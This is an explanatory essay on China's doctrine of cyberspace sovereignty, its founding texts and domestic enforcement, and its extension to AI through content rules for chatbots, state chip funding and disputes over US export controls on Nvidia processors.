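# China's doctrine of cyberspace sovereignty and its drive for self-reliance in AI

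## What China means by cyberspace sovereignty

Cyberspace sovereignty (*wangluo zhuquan*, also translated as cyber, internet or network sovereignty) is the Chinese government's doctrine that a state holds supreme authority over the networks, data and online activity in its territory. Officials use it to justify censorship, data rules and a preference for domestic suppliers at home, and they promote it abroad as a principle that every state should accept. China's leader, Xi Jinping, put it first in a program for reforming global internet governance in a speech in Wuzhen on 16 December 2015.

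The doctrine first concerned websites and online speech, but a government that objects to outsiders deciding what its citizens read has similar reasons to object when outsiders decide which processors its companies can buy. Over the following decade, China's leaders extended the aim of control to artificial intelligence (AI). They sought self-reliance (*zili ziqiang*) in chips, software and models, while the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Governments in Europe and elsewhere adopted their own sovereignty policies, partly in imitation of China and partly in opposition to it.

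### The founding texts

The Chinese government first prominently stated the idea of cyberspace sovereignty in June 2010, in a white paper called *The Internet in China* (copy held by the National Security Archive). The white paper says that the internet within Chinese territory is "under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty" and that foreigners there must therefore obey Chinese law, as citizens must. It also has a chapter on guaranteeing free speech online and a long list of content that nobody may publish, from subversion of state power to rumors.

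In November 2014 the Chinese government sought foreign endorsement of cyberspace sovereignty at the first World Internet Conference, which it convened in Wuzhen. Franz-Stefan Gady reported in HuffPost that near the end of the conference, the organizers sent a draft declaration to participants' hotel rooms late at night. The text, printed in The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014), had nine points. One called on states to respect each country's right to develop, use and govern the internet, and to "refrain from abusing resource and technological strengths" to violate another country's sovereignty. Izumi Aizu, a civil society participant, sent the organizers a written reservation, which Mueller (2014) passed on to a mailing list in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*. The conference closed without adopting the declaration.

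Xi spoke in person at the second conference. The official English text, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015), contains four principles and five proposals. The principles are respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. Xi used the word sovereignty only in the first. He argued that the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter gives each country the right to choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies, and to take part in international governance as an equal. In return, he said, no country should pursue "cyber hegemony", interfere in the internal affairs of others or support cyber activities that undermine their security. The principle of good order bears on sovereignty indirectly, because Xi argued there that order guarantees freedom and that cyberspace is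 subject to the rule of law, which in practice means national law.

The five proposals were to build internet infrastructure, create a platform for cultural exchange, develop the online economy, maintain cyber security and build a fairer system of governance. Most of this is development policy. The governance proposal is the closest to sovereignty, since Xi asked for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation" and an end to decisions by one party or a few. Two other proposals also touch on it. In the one on security, Xi opposed cyber surveillance, and in the one on the economy, he welcomed foreign companies as long as they obeyed Chinese law. Neither Xi nor the conference organizers' closing statement, translated in DigiChina's *Wuzhen Initiative* (2015), repeated the 2014 language about technological strengths. The statement kept respect for national sovereignty and added a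 larger role for companies, civil organizations and "other stakeholders".

China's legislature wrote the doctrine into the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 June 2017. Article 1 lists safeguarding cyberspace sovereignty among the law's purposes (DigiChina's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2018). The amendment of October 2025 kept this purpose (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

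The rule about technological advantage reappeared in March 2017 in the government's international cyberspace strategy, published in full by Xinhua as *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (2017). Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, reproduces the strategy's passage on sovereignty in *China's conception of cyber sovereignty* (2020) and calls it the most elaborate discussion of the subject in any policy document. Much of the passage repeats Xi's speech almost word for word, but it adds that no country should "leverage its advantage to undermine the security" of other countries' supply chains for information technology. That sentence bears more directly on the later dispute over AI chips than anything else in the founding texts, and Chinese diplomats wrote it more than five years before Washington first restricted sales of the chips.

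In none of these texts did officials define sovereignty in cyberspace with any precision. Three research bodies offered a definition in October 2019: the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University, in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019). For Wuhan University and its two partners, it is the extension of national sovereignty to cyberspace, a state's "supremacy and independence" regarding the entities, behavior, infrastructure, information and governance of cyberspace in its territory. They list four rights:

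- Independence: a state may choose its path of development, its model of regulation and its internet policies free from external interference.
- Equality: it may take part in global governance, and in writing international rules, on an equal footing.
- Jurisdiction: it may legislate for, administer and judge what happens online in its territory, and may ask other states for judicial help against harmful acts committed from theirs.
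- Self-defense: it may take lawful measures under the UN Charter to protect its interests in cyberspace from outside infringement.

The institutes deny that any of this means isolation or dividing the internet into segments. Yet the claim is contentious because the list includes information. Few governments would dispute China's authority over cables and data centers on Chinese soil, but authority over information covers any foreign web page that a person in China might open.

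### A claim of right and the capacity to enforce it

Creemers divides the doctrine into a claimed right and the capacity to enforce it. The claim has three parts. First, a government has the right, against other states, to control all online activity under its jurisdiction, whatever outsiders may think about universal rights to free expression or access to information. It may also organize its digital industries as it sees fit, with subsidies or with security reviews of foreign products. Second, states have final authority over non-state actors, foreign and domestic, though companies and engineers can advise. Third, states should be equal, with none holding a dominant position in internet governance. Creemers takes the call for equality to be aimed at the United States, and notes that it appeals to small and medium-sized countries whose support China wants.

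China could not count on other governments to accept its idea of cyberspace sovereignty, so its officials began putting it into practice at home. Creemers groups the measures under territorialization, indigenization and investment.

Indigenization means replacing foreign technology with technology from domestic suppliers. In 2014 a party journal claimed that 82 percent of China's servers, 95.6 percent of its operating systems and 91.7 percent of its databases were foreign. When Microsoft announced that year that it would stop supporting Windows XP, which most Chinese computers still ran, the government barred Windows 8 from its own systems. The government tried to develop domestic alternatives through research funding, university places, procurement preferences and state venture capital, though the venture funds achieved less than planners had hoped.

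Territorial control had a longer history and, by Creemers's account, more success. Its best-known instrument is the Great Firewall, a filtering system that the authorities set up in the late 1990s. The firewall operates mainly at the international gateways, the few points where Chinese networks connect with the rest of the world, and removes foreign content that Beijing cannot otherwise control. It blocks, among other things, sites that support the Falun Gong religious movement or the Tibetan and Uyghur causes, critical foreign news outlets, social networks that played a part in the Arab Spring, and pornography. Engineers also update the system to counter tools for getting around it. Some commercial virtual private networks work less well around major national celebrations, and the anonymity network Tor does not work reliably from China.

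China also uses regulation to restrict foreign internet companies. From 2000 the authorities required online operators to hold licenses and limited foreign stakes in joint ventures, and later rules shut foreign companies out of online news and publishing altogether. Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010, after discovering state-backed hacking of its user data. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu came to dominate the market, and officials trust them far more on politically sensitive matters than they would a foreign company.

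A 2015 attack on GitHub, an American platform for software developers, fits the doctrine badly. The attackers allegedly used the Great Firewall's infrastructure to launch the assault, known as the "Great Cannon". If the allegation is right, they used a system built to guard China's own cyberspace to disrupt a foreign service, in the same year that Xi asked states to respect each other's cyberspace.

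Data localization, the requirement to keep data on servers inside the country, applies the territorial idea to records. Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law (original numbering) requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store in mainland China the personal information and "important data" they gather there. They may send it abroad only when business truly requires it and after a security assessment. Critical infrastructure covers power, water, transport, finance, communications and anything else whose failure might seriously endanger national security or the public interest.

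Legislators left "important data" undefined, although forty foreign business groups had asked for changes to the draft law. In April 2017 regulators proposed extending the localization duty to every owner, manager or service provider of a network. They dropped the plan after arguments within the government and opposition at the World Trade Organization led by the United States and Japan. Two more drafts followed in 2019, one of them strongly influenced by European law, but neither had taken effect when Creemers finished his study at the end of that year. He attributes the delays to a dilemma, since localization protects data from foreign intelligence services and helps Chinese cloud companies, but a broad rule is hard to enforce thoroughly and burdens businesses with paperwork.

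### Where the doctrine came from

Creemers traces the Chinese attachment to sovereignty to the concessions, districts of Chinese cities where foreign powers exercised their own jurisdiction. After the First World War, China expected to recover the German concessions in Shandong in return for helping the Allies, but the peacemakers gave them to Japan. Many Chinese concluded that the great powers used international law to serve their own interests, and that China needed power more than legal arguments. In 1989, Western governments supported the Tiananmen protesters, and many in the West expected the Communist Party to fall as its counterparts in Eastern Europe had. Fearing unrest at home, the leadership made "stability maintenance" central to its policy and came to see Western talk of human rights as an attempt to subvert its rule. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National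 Security Agency, disclosed the scale of American electronic surveillance, and Chinese officials began to worry about hidden access points in the foreign equipment their networks used.

The doctrine predates Snowden's disclosures. Tai and Zhu (2022), in *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty*, date its official debut to 2010 and explain it as a reaction to Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State. In January of that year, Clinton made "internet freedom" a priority of American foreign policy and singled out Chinese censorship. Chinese commentators first accused the US of hegemony, but by June the government had switched to the language of sovereignty in the white paper. China's quarrel with Google took place in the same months, as Saiget (2010) reported in *China defends Internet 'Great Firewall'*.

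Snowden may still have helped the doctrine to spread. Tai and Zhu counted uses of the Chinese term in the print edition of *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, and found none before 2012, 2 that year, 5 in 2013, 15 in 2014 and a peak of 44 in 2016. Use of the term rose steeply after Snowden's disclosures, but also after the founding in 2014 of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator, so yearly counts cannot separate the two causes. The regulator's first director, Lu Wei, promoted the concept energetically at home and abroad. Tai and Zhu give him much of the credit, and point out that the newspaper did not mention the term for 15 months after he left office, though they allow that censors may have removed articles afterwards.

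Chinese officials and scholars tend to attach the word "sovereignty" to any field where the state seems to be losing control, and have spoken of educational, cultural, currency and judicial sovereignty. Tai and Zhu call these "compound sovereignties" and describe a recurring sequence. The state sees foreign influence growing in a field, declares the field a matter of sovereignty, and then gains legitimacy at home by defending it. Chinese users often dislike internet controls, but calling them a matter of sovereignty presents them as a defense of the nation. This works less well abroad, where the word doesn't have the same emotional force.

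Tai and Zhu agree with Creemers about the old grievances. They are more cautious than he is about inferring the doctrine from China's policies, because a government that promotes cyberspace sovereignty will also regulate the internet for other reasons, and Chinese industrial policy sought independence from foreign technology long before anyone used the term. This is a fair warning against treating every Chinese internet rule as part of one design. Their claim that the doctrine is a Chinese phenomenon more than an authoritarian one is less convincing. The history explains the doctrine's vocabulary well, but is less useful for explaining what the censors block, and Tai and Zhu acknowledge that an authoritarian government can use the tradition for its own purposes.

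### Objections and the Chinese reply

Human rights organizations object that the doctrine protects governments from outsiders but does not protect citizens from their governments. During the 2014 conference, Amnesty International's *Internet freedom faces new attack as China seeks to shape global web* (2014) treated China's growing influence over the rules as a further sign of a sustained attack on internet freedom. Article 12 of the Cybersecurity Law supports this objection. It says the state protects the right to use networks "in accordance with the law", but it also forbids users to endanger "national honor", incite subversion or disrupt the social order with false information, which lets the authorities decide how far the right extends. The underlying disagreement is about sovereignty itself. Since 1945 Western governments have increasingly treated sovereignty as conditional on respect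 for human rights, whereas Chinese writers widely assume that human rights are subordinate to it.

Under multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society make decisions about the internet alongside governments. Its defenders raise a separate objection, that if states had the last word, the people who build and operate the network would lose their say in how it works. The main example of this governance is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system. Chinese officials answered that the existing arrangement already favored one state, since ICANN managed the system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce and, as an American corporation, could one day be ordered to limit its services to China. They stayed away from ICANN's meetings between 2001 and 2009, partly because Taiwan took part on equal terms,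 and proposed moving its functions to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

China now speaks of "multi-party" governance, which gives non-state bodies a recognized but consultative role. Creemers advises against making much of this concession, because many Chinese industry associations answer to ministries or have party-appointed leaders. In practice, the conflict has been milder than the rhetoric. ICANN opened an office in Beijing and ended its contract with the US government. Tai and Zhu find no major Chinese attempt to overhaul the institutions after an effort to strengthen the UN agency failed in 2012.

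Chinese commentators answer critics by accusing them of hypocrisy. They argue that the United States has built up military cyber forces and the European Union has imposed its General Data Protection Regulation, and that both are exercises of sovereign power over cyberspace. This is a strong reply to anyone who holds that sovereignty has no place online, a position no government still defends. American law obliges US companies to hand over data for investigations even when they store it abroad, European authorities enforce bans on Nazi symbols, and UN expert groups agreed in 2013 and again in 2015 that state sovereignty applies to the use of information technology. But the reply fails against Amnesty, because the European Union's rules on how companies handle personal data do not show that a state may silence its critics. The German parliamentary experts who warn of a loss of "digital sovereignty"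 are also unlikely to support censorship on the Chinese scale.

### Disagreement within China

Chinese scholars rarely dispute the principle in print, but they disagree about what it covers. Fang, Zou and Zhu (2016), in *Research on Cyberspace Sovereignty*, treat denials that cyber sovereignty exists as errors to correct. Fang Binxing, the lead author, is widely known as the father of the Great Firewall. Tai and Zhu found that between 2010 and 2014, writers linked to the military equated the principle with defense against online threats, while those around the foreign ministry used it to mean equality in international institutions. Later authors used the term for the state's lawmaking power, independence from foreign technology, keeping Chinese data away from outsiders, and the free flow of data that a growing technology sector needs. Some of these aims conflict. Tai and Zhu conclude that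 the vagueness is deliberate, since officials had a decade to settle the meaning and made little attempt to. Their evidence comes from journals and newspapers that publish within limits acceptable to the party, so it may understate how far opinions differ.

A 2017 dispute over a version of Windows made for Chinese government offices shows that the disagreement has practical consequences. Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a veteran advocate of domestic operating systems, wanted to keep it off the government's procurement list. He argued that state systems should be independent and controllable (*zizhu kekong*), the official standard for technology that foreign suppliers or governments cannot cut off or subvert. Wang Jun, chief engineer at a body that carries out security reviews, replied that a Chinese replacement was not necessarily the best choice, because switching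 would be expensive, existing software might not run, and a domestic system would have different risks and not necessarily be safer.

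## How the doctrine was extended from networks to AI

The question behind Ni and Wang's dispute over Windows was how far China could safely rely on foreign technology. Xi had addressed it more than a year earlier, in his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* of 19 April 2016. ("Informatization" is the official term for spreading information technology through the economy and government.) Xi noted that four of the world's ten strongest internet companies were Chinese, but warned that size would not protect them. If a company depends on other countries for its core components, he said, others hold the "vital gate" of its supply chain. He compared such a company to a house built on another person's foundation, saying that the house could collapse at the first blow, however large and beautiful it was.

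Xi used this argument to extend the case for control from websites to components. The Great Firewall and the licensing rules had shielded Chinese internet companies from foreign competitors, but they offered no protection if a foreign supplier stopped selling processors.

Xi was less clear about the remedy. Some people, he said, wanted to give up foreign technology and start afresh, while others thought China could only catch up by building on what others had already made. He thought both views had some merit but were too absolute. China had to develop the most important technologies itself, because it couldn't obtain them with money or by offering access to its market, but researchers who cut themselves off from the world would overestimate how good they were. He therefore wanted officials to sort technologies into four groups: those China could import as long as they were "secure and controllable",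 those it could import and then improve on, those it could develop with foreign partners, and those it had to make alone. He didn't say which technologies belonged in which group, so both Ni and Wang could have cited him in support of their positions.

He also admitted that earlier spending on core technology had produced few clear results, partly, he thought, because projects ended in reports that nobody used. He wanted people to use Chinese products despite their early faults, because developers would correct the faults only if the products were in use.

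### The price of replacing Windows

The government edition of Windows was meant to fit Xi's first group, foreign technology that China could control. Microsoft developed it in a joint venture with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that also works for the military. The Chinese side held 51 percent of the venture and could inspect the software, according to WSJ's *New Windows Unveiled for China*. Creemers recounts that Wang Jun praised this arrangement in 2017 and said the security reviews did not discriminate by nationality.

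Nine years later, in August 2026, the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked bodies to uninstall the system, according to unnamed people cited in *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026). The joint venture had planned to retire it in February 2027, and the earlier date surprised some affected employees. Stan (2026), in *China is ripping Windows 10 out of its state agencies*, attributes the news to Bloomberg. The unnamed people said the ministry's reason was data security but gave no details, and Microsoft said it knew of no incident, so the removal does not settle whether Ni was right about the risk. Wang's warning about cost is better supported. Kannan (2026), in *China orders state agencies to ditch Windows ahead of schedule*, points out that agencies moving to Chinese Linux-based systems must test their applications, check hardware drivers, retrain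 staff and adapt software written for Windows. The order covers only government and state-affiliated bodies, and the public can still buy Windows.

In other cases the policy has gone against Chinese companies' interests. Creemers describes how state-owned China Mobile came under pressure to build its third-generation phone network on a Chinese standard, against its own business judgment. The technology was inferior, few handset makers supported it, and the company fell behind its competitors. When banking regulators later issued rules favoring "secure and controllable" technology, Chinese banks quietly lobbied against them, fearing they would have to buy worse or less secure products. American officials also protested, and the regulators withdrew the rules.

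### Legal control of AI models

Chinese regulators applied the doctrine's rules on content to AI with little change. Seven central government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or spreads false information, much as earlier rules did for websites. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a company is responsible for what its chatbot generates even if no employee wrote or read it.

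The Measures do not apply to a Chinese company that uses its chatbot only for research or internally. Before opening it to the public, the company must be able to show that its training data and any model it built on came from lawful sources, and that it had consent or another legal basis for using personal information. If people labeled the data, the company must give them written rules and spot-check their work. It must also take steps against discrimination in the model's design and training.

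Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which covers almost any general chatbot. The company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures do not define what counts as passing but refer to other state rules, so officials can tighten or relax the test without rewriting the Measures. The company must also sign agreements with registered users, set up a channel for complaints, label generated images and video, and guard against overuse by minors.

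If the chatbot produces illegal content after its release, the company must stop it, correct the model (for instance, by further training) and report the matter. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from, how workers labeled it and how the algorithm works.

Article 20 acts as a digital border. If a service offered from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. Leading Western chatbots did not last long in China, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the Berlin research institute MERICS. The authorities also blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing AI models. MERICS credits the protected market with helping Chinese developers grow, but adds that American rules also kept foreign models out. Chinese search engines had similar protection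 after Google left.

An October 2025 amendment brought AI into the Cybersecurity Law. A new article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up computing power and training data, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. It is a statement of policy with few concrete duties for companies.

China still has no general AI law. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster work on AI legislation that year (Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation*, 2026). In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said it would speed up an AI law (IT Home's *Planning Agency to Speed Up the AI Law*, 2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, again promised a "comprehensive" law, with further legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing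 Jobs?* (Zhou, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plan, which includes safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, regular reviews to remove outdated rules, and "sandboxes" in which companies can try out products under supervision. Companies would also be expected to disclose risks and report incidents. Much of this resembles European regulation. The political content rules are already in force, and Wang did not indicate that a general law would loosen them.

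### Building a domestic supply

A government can keep foreign chatbots out by law, but it needs more than legislation to produce its own processors. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body of about two dozen officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told members to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software and to build an "independent and controllable" system in which the two work together. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xinhua's official account, lists the means, including tax policy, government procurement, intellectual property rules and training. Xi also called for new AI laws and early warning of risks, so the session covered legal control as well as domestic supply.

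Xi was describing what is usually called the AI stack, the layers that AI depends on. Chips are at the bottom and do the calculations. Software frameworks sit above them and let developers build and train a model without writing every operation from scratch. Models and their applications are at the top. A country can be strong in one layer and dependent in another, which is the weakness Xi had described in 2016 with the image of the house.

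The state spends most heavily on chips, since factories are expensive and foreign governments can block the equipment. MERICS reports that the national chip fund, known as the "Big Fund", had 139 billion yuan in its first phase, from 2014 to 2019, 204 billion in its second, and 340 billion, almost as much as the first two together, in a third announced in 2024. The first phase invested across the supply chain and the second was supposed to address particular weaknesses, but both put large sums into manufacturing the chips themselves. Provinces and cities have added funds, and a Shenzhen state fund often invests alongside Huawei, the telecommunications company that leads the chip effort. The money helped build up China's leading makers of processors and memory, but another favored company, Tsinghua Unigroup, collapsed.

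The government relies mainly on large technology companies for frameworks. Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Huawei opened the code of MindSpore in 2020. Most Chinese developers still prefer PyTorch and TensorFlow, which came from American companies. When MERICS searched Gitee, a state-backed Chinese site for sharing code, it found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 for each of the American frameworks. Search results are a crude measure of use, but the gap is wide, and Huawei itself adapts the American frameworks to run on its chips. Washington would find it hard to withdraw these frameworks because anyone may copy and modify their code, so the dependence is less dangerous than it looks.

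Model developers receive the least direct help. Local governments support them mainly with computing vouchers, which typically cover 20 to 50 percent of a start-up's spending on computing power. Shenzhen, the most generous, capped its vouchers at 500 million yuan a year for all companies combined. Even the first phase of the chip fund was 278 times that amount, although the fund covered several years and Shenzhen's cap is one city's annual budget. Private money, a protected market and freely available foreign research did more for Chinese models than subsidies did. Public investment in computing has also been wasteful. MERICS cites an estimate that up to 80 percent of newly built capacity was idle.

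The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues to promote both core technologies and applications. At the November press conference, officials of the planning agency promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in core technologies, and policies to get the first units of new Chinese products into use (Zhou). These policies address Xi's 2016 complaint about unused research. According to Yicai's *Improving the "AI+" Policy System* (2026), the agency favors using AI for dangerous or dirty work such as mining and disaster relief, and plans test centers that share computing power, models and data within an industry.

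### One policy or two?

Whether self-reliance in AI extends cyberspace sovereignty depends partly on how the doctrine is defined. If it includes the capacity to enforce a claim, as in Creemers's analysis, Chinese chips fall under it almost automatically. But so does any industrial policy for computers, and the doctrine would then explain very little.

The official texts only partly support a link between the doctrine and AI. The word "sovereignty" does not appear in Xinhua's account of the Politburo session. It appears once in the English translation of the central government's generative AI measures, in the ban on inciting "subversion of national sovereignty", but the Chinese term there is *guojia zhengquan* (state power), the standard wording for political crimes. The measures' stated purposes are national security and the public interest. Only the Cybersecurity Law covers both AI and cyberspace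 sovereignty, and it does so in separate articles.

Xi's speeches bring cyber sovereignty and technological self-reliance closer together. In a 2016 speech, he praised cyber sovereignty in the section on security, after a long passage on core technology. In *Redouble Our Efforts to Strengthen Cyber Capabilities*, Xi (2018) again included both in one program, with homegrown innovation among the domestic goals and sovereignty among the principles for international governance, but he did not derive either from the other.

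Self-reliance is also older than the doctrine, as Tai and Zhu pointed out. China restricted foreign encryption technology in 1999, tried to impose its own wireless security standard in 2003, and in 2007 required domestic security products in its more sensitive networks. After the 2018 speech, Xi visited chip and fiber-optic companies in Wuhan and praised what China had achieved even earlier, in industrial isolation during the Cold War, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center*.

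The same visit took place during a growing dispute with the United States over trade and technology, and American pressure is the other obvious explanation. MERICS calls the emphasis on AI sovereignty "a relatively recent turn" and connects it with US export controls, noting that earlier Chinese documents still called for international cooperation. China continued to call for cooperation in 2025, though at the Politburo session Xi applied it more to global rules and aid for poorer countries than to China's own supply of chips. MERICS fairly describes priorities in AI policy, but the controls do not explain the goal of self-reliance, because Xi was already demanding it in the most important technologies in 2016, when the chip fund was two years old. The controls better explain the policy's urgency and, probably, the size of the fund's third phase.

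They also cannot explain why officials reject technology that China can still get. Microsoft was still updating the government edition of Windows when the security ministry ordered its removal, and Beijing has limited purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow. The older fear of foreign access to Chinese systems, which Snowden's disclosures had sharpened, explains these decisions better than a fear of being cut off, although a wish to guarantee customers for Chinese suppliers would lead to the same decisions. The rules for chatbots directly extend the doctrine. The drive for domestic chips is an older policy that came to share the doctrine's concern with foreign control, and American restrictions then led Beijing to give it more money and a higher priority.

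## Chinese AI chips and models under US export controls

The American restrictions that made China's chip program urgent have changed direction several times. They first targeted Huawei, which the US Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2019. Foreign organizations on the list need a license to buy specified American technology. In 2020 the department extended the controls to foreign factories that use American equipment to make chips for Huawei. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that had made its AI processors.

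In October 2022 the department applied controls to China as a whole, blocking Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors and much of the machinery for making advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the limits. For the A800 and H800, Nvidia cut the speed at which processors exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 the department blocked the A800 and H800 too, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need to train and run large models.

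In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for H20 sales to China, which it expected to refuse, but in August it approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Later that year, after a summit with Xi, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers and imposed a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

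Washington tightened the rules on Chinese companies abroad while relaxing those on direct sales. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licenses, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from someone else's data center. The Biden administration had tried to restrict this in January 2025, but its successor dropped the rule four months later.

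On 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H200s, each of which is rated at a little under 16,000 units. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on.

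China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the measure disrupted the stability of global supply chains. Chinese diplomats had made much the same complaint in the 2017 cyberspace strategy.

### Why Beijing refused chips it could buy

Chinese officials began to obstruct Nvidia's sales just as Washington was allowing them again. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20. The regulator based the summons on the Cybersecurity Law and two data laws, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The regulator also cited a proposal by American lawmakers to put location tracking into exported chips, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia could already build chips with remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or any means of remote control.

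A summons is not a penalty, but Chinese buyers knew what had happened to Micron, an American memory maker. Micron failed a security review in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

China then broadened its limits on Nvidia chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that in August 2025 officials discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the antitrust regulator found that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 merger approval, and Beijing in effect blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In January 2026 officials told some companies that they could buy the H200 only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to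 special cases* (2026). Yet that same month they let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 H200s.

Chinese companies did not always receive the chips they ordered. By early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

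Yang and Tong explain the Chinese government's refusal of such chips, despite its shortage of computing power, as forced import substitution. They argue that Alibaba and Tencent would choose Nvidia as long as they could, and Chinese chips would stay immature for lack of demanding customers. In 2016, Xi had made the same case for using imperfect Chinese products. Two members of Trump's cabinet may have strengthened the case by saying publicly that H20 sales could slow Huawei's growth, after which Chinese commentators became more skeptical of the chip.

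Some observers saw the bans as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans its biggest tech companies from acquiring Nvidia chips, says report*. That may have been true in 2025, but it doesn't explain why Beijing held back the H200 once Washington had offered it. Fear of foreign access explains the strict policy on government work, but it is a less persuasive explanation for the treatment of large developers. In July 2026, officials reportedly told them that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prefer Chinese processors for inference, the running of finished models. Officials who seriously expected sabotage would probably not let the country's most important developers train on these chips. The split fits a policy of reserving inference, the larger and easier market, for domestic suppliers while importing the training chips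 they cannot yet replace.

### From design to software

Chinese companies are strongest in chip design. Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads all sell AI processors, and Huawei's current Ascend 950 series is by some measures roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, according to analysts cited in AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The designers' main weakness in 2025 was their dependence on Western design software. Washington briefly required export licenses for the software, but withdrew the requirement that July after Beijing agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets. Huawei is leading an effort to replace the software.

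Manufacturing is a much tighter limit. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of processors, was the only Chinese company able to produce 7-nanometer chips when MERICS examined the industry in 2025. The figure labels a generation of technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of that capacity, and all other designers competed for the rest. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits for Nvidia. The Dutch company ASML makes them, with American components.

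SMIC's monthly capacity rose by about a tenth in the year to September 2026, to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers. But that total covers everything SMIC makes, from simple controllers upward, so it is a poor measure of its capacity to make AI processors. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry analyst who still named the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck. The article appeared in Global Times, a party-owned newspaper that has little reason to exaggerate Chinese weaknesses.

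Finished processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies could not produce in 2025. Huawei reportedly used stocks it had bought from South Korea before the controls began. It has since designed its own memory for the Ascend 950 but has published few details about production, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT, the version with faster and larger memory, by 60 percent and told customers that components were in short supply, without saying which ones.

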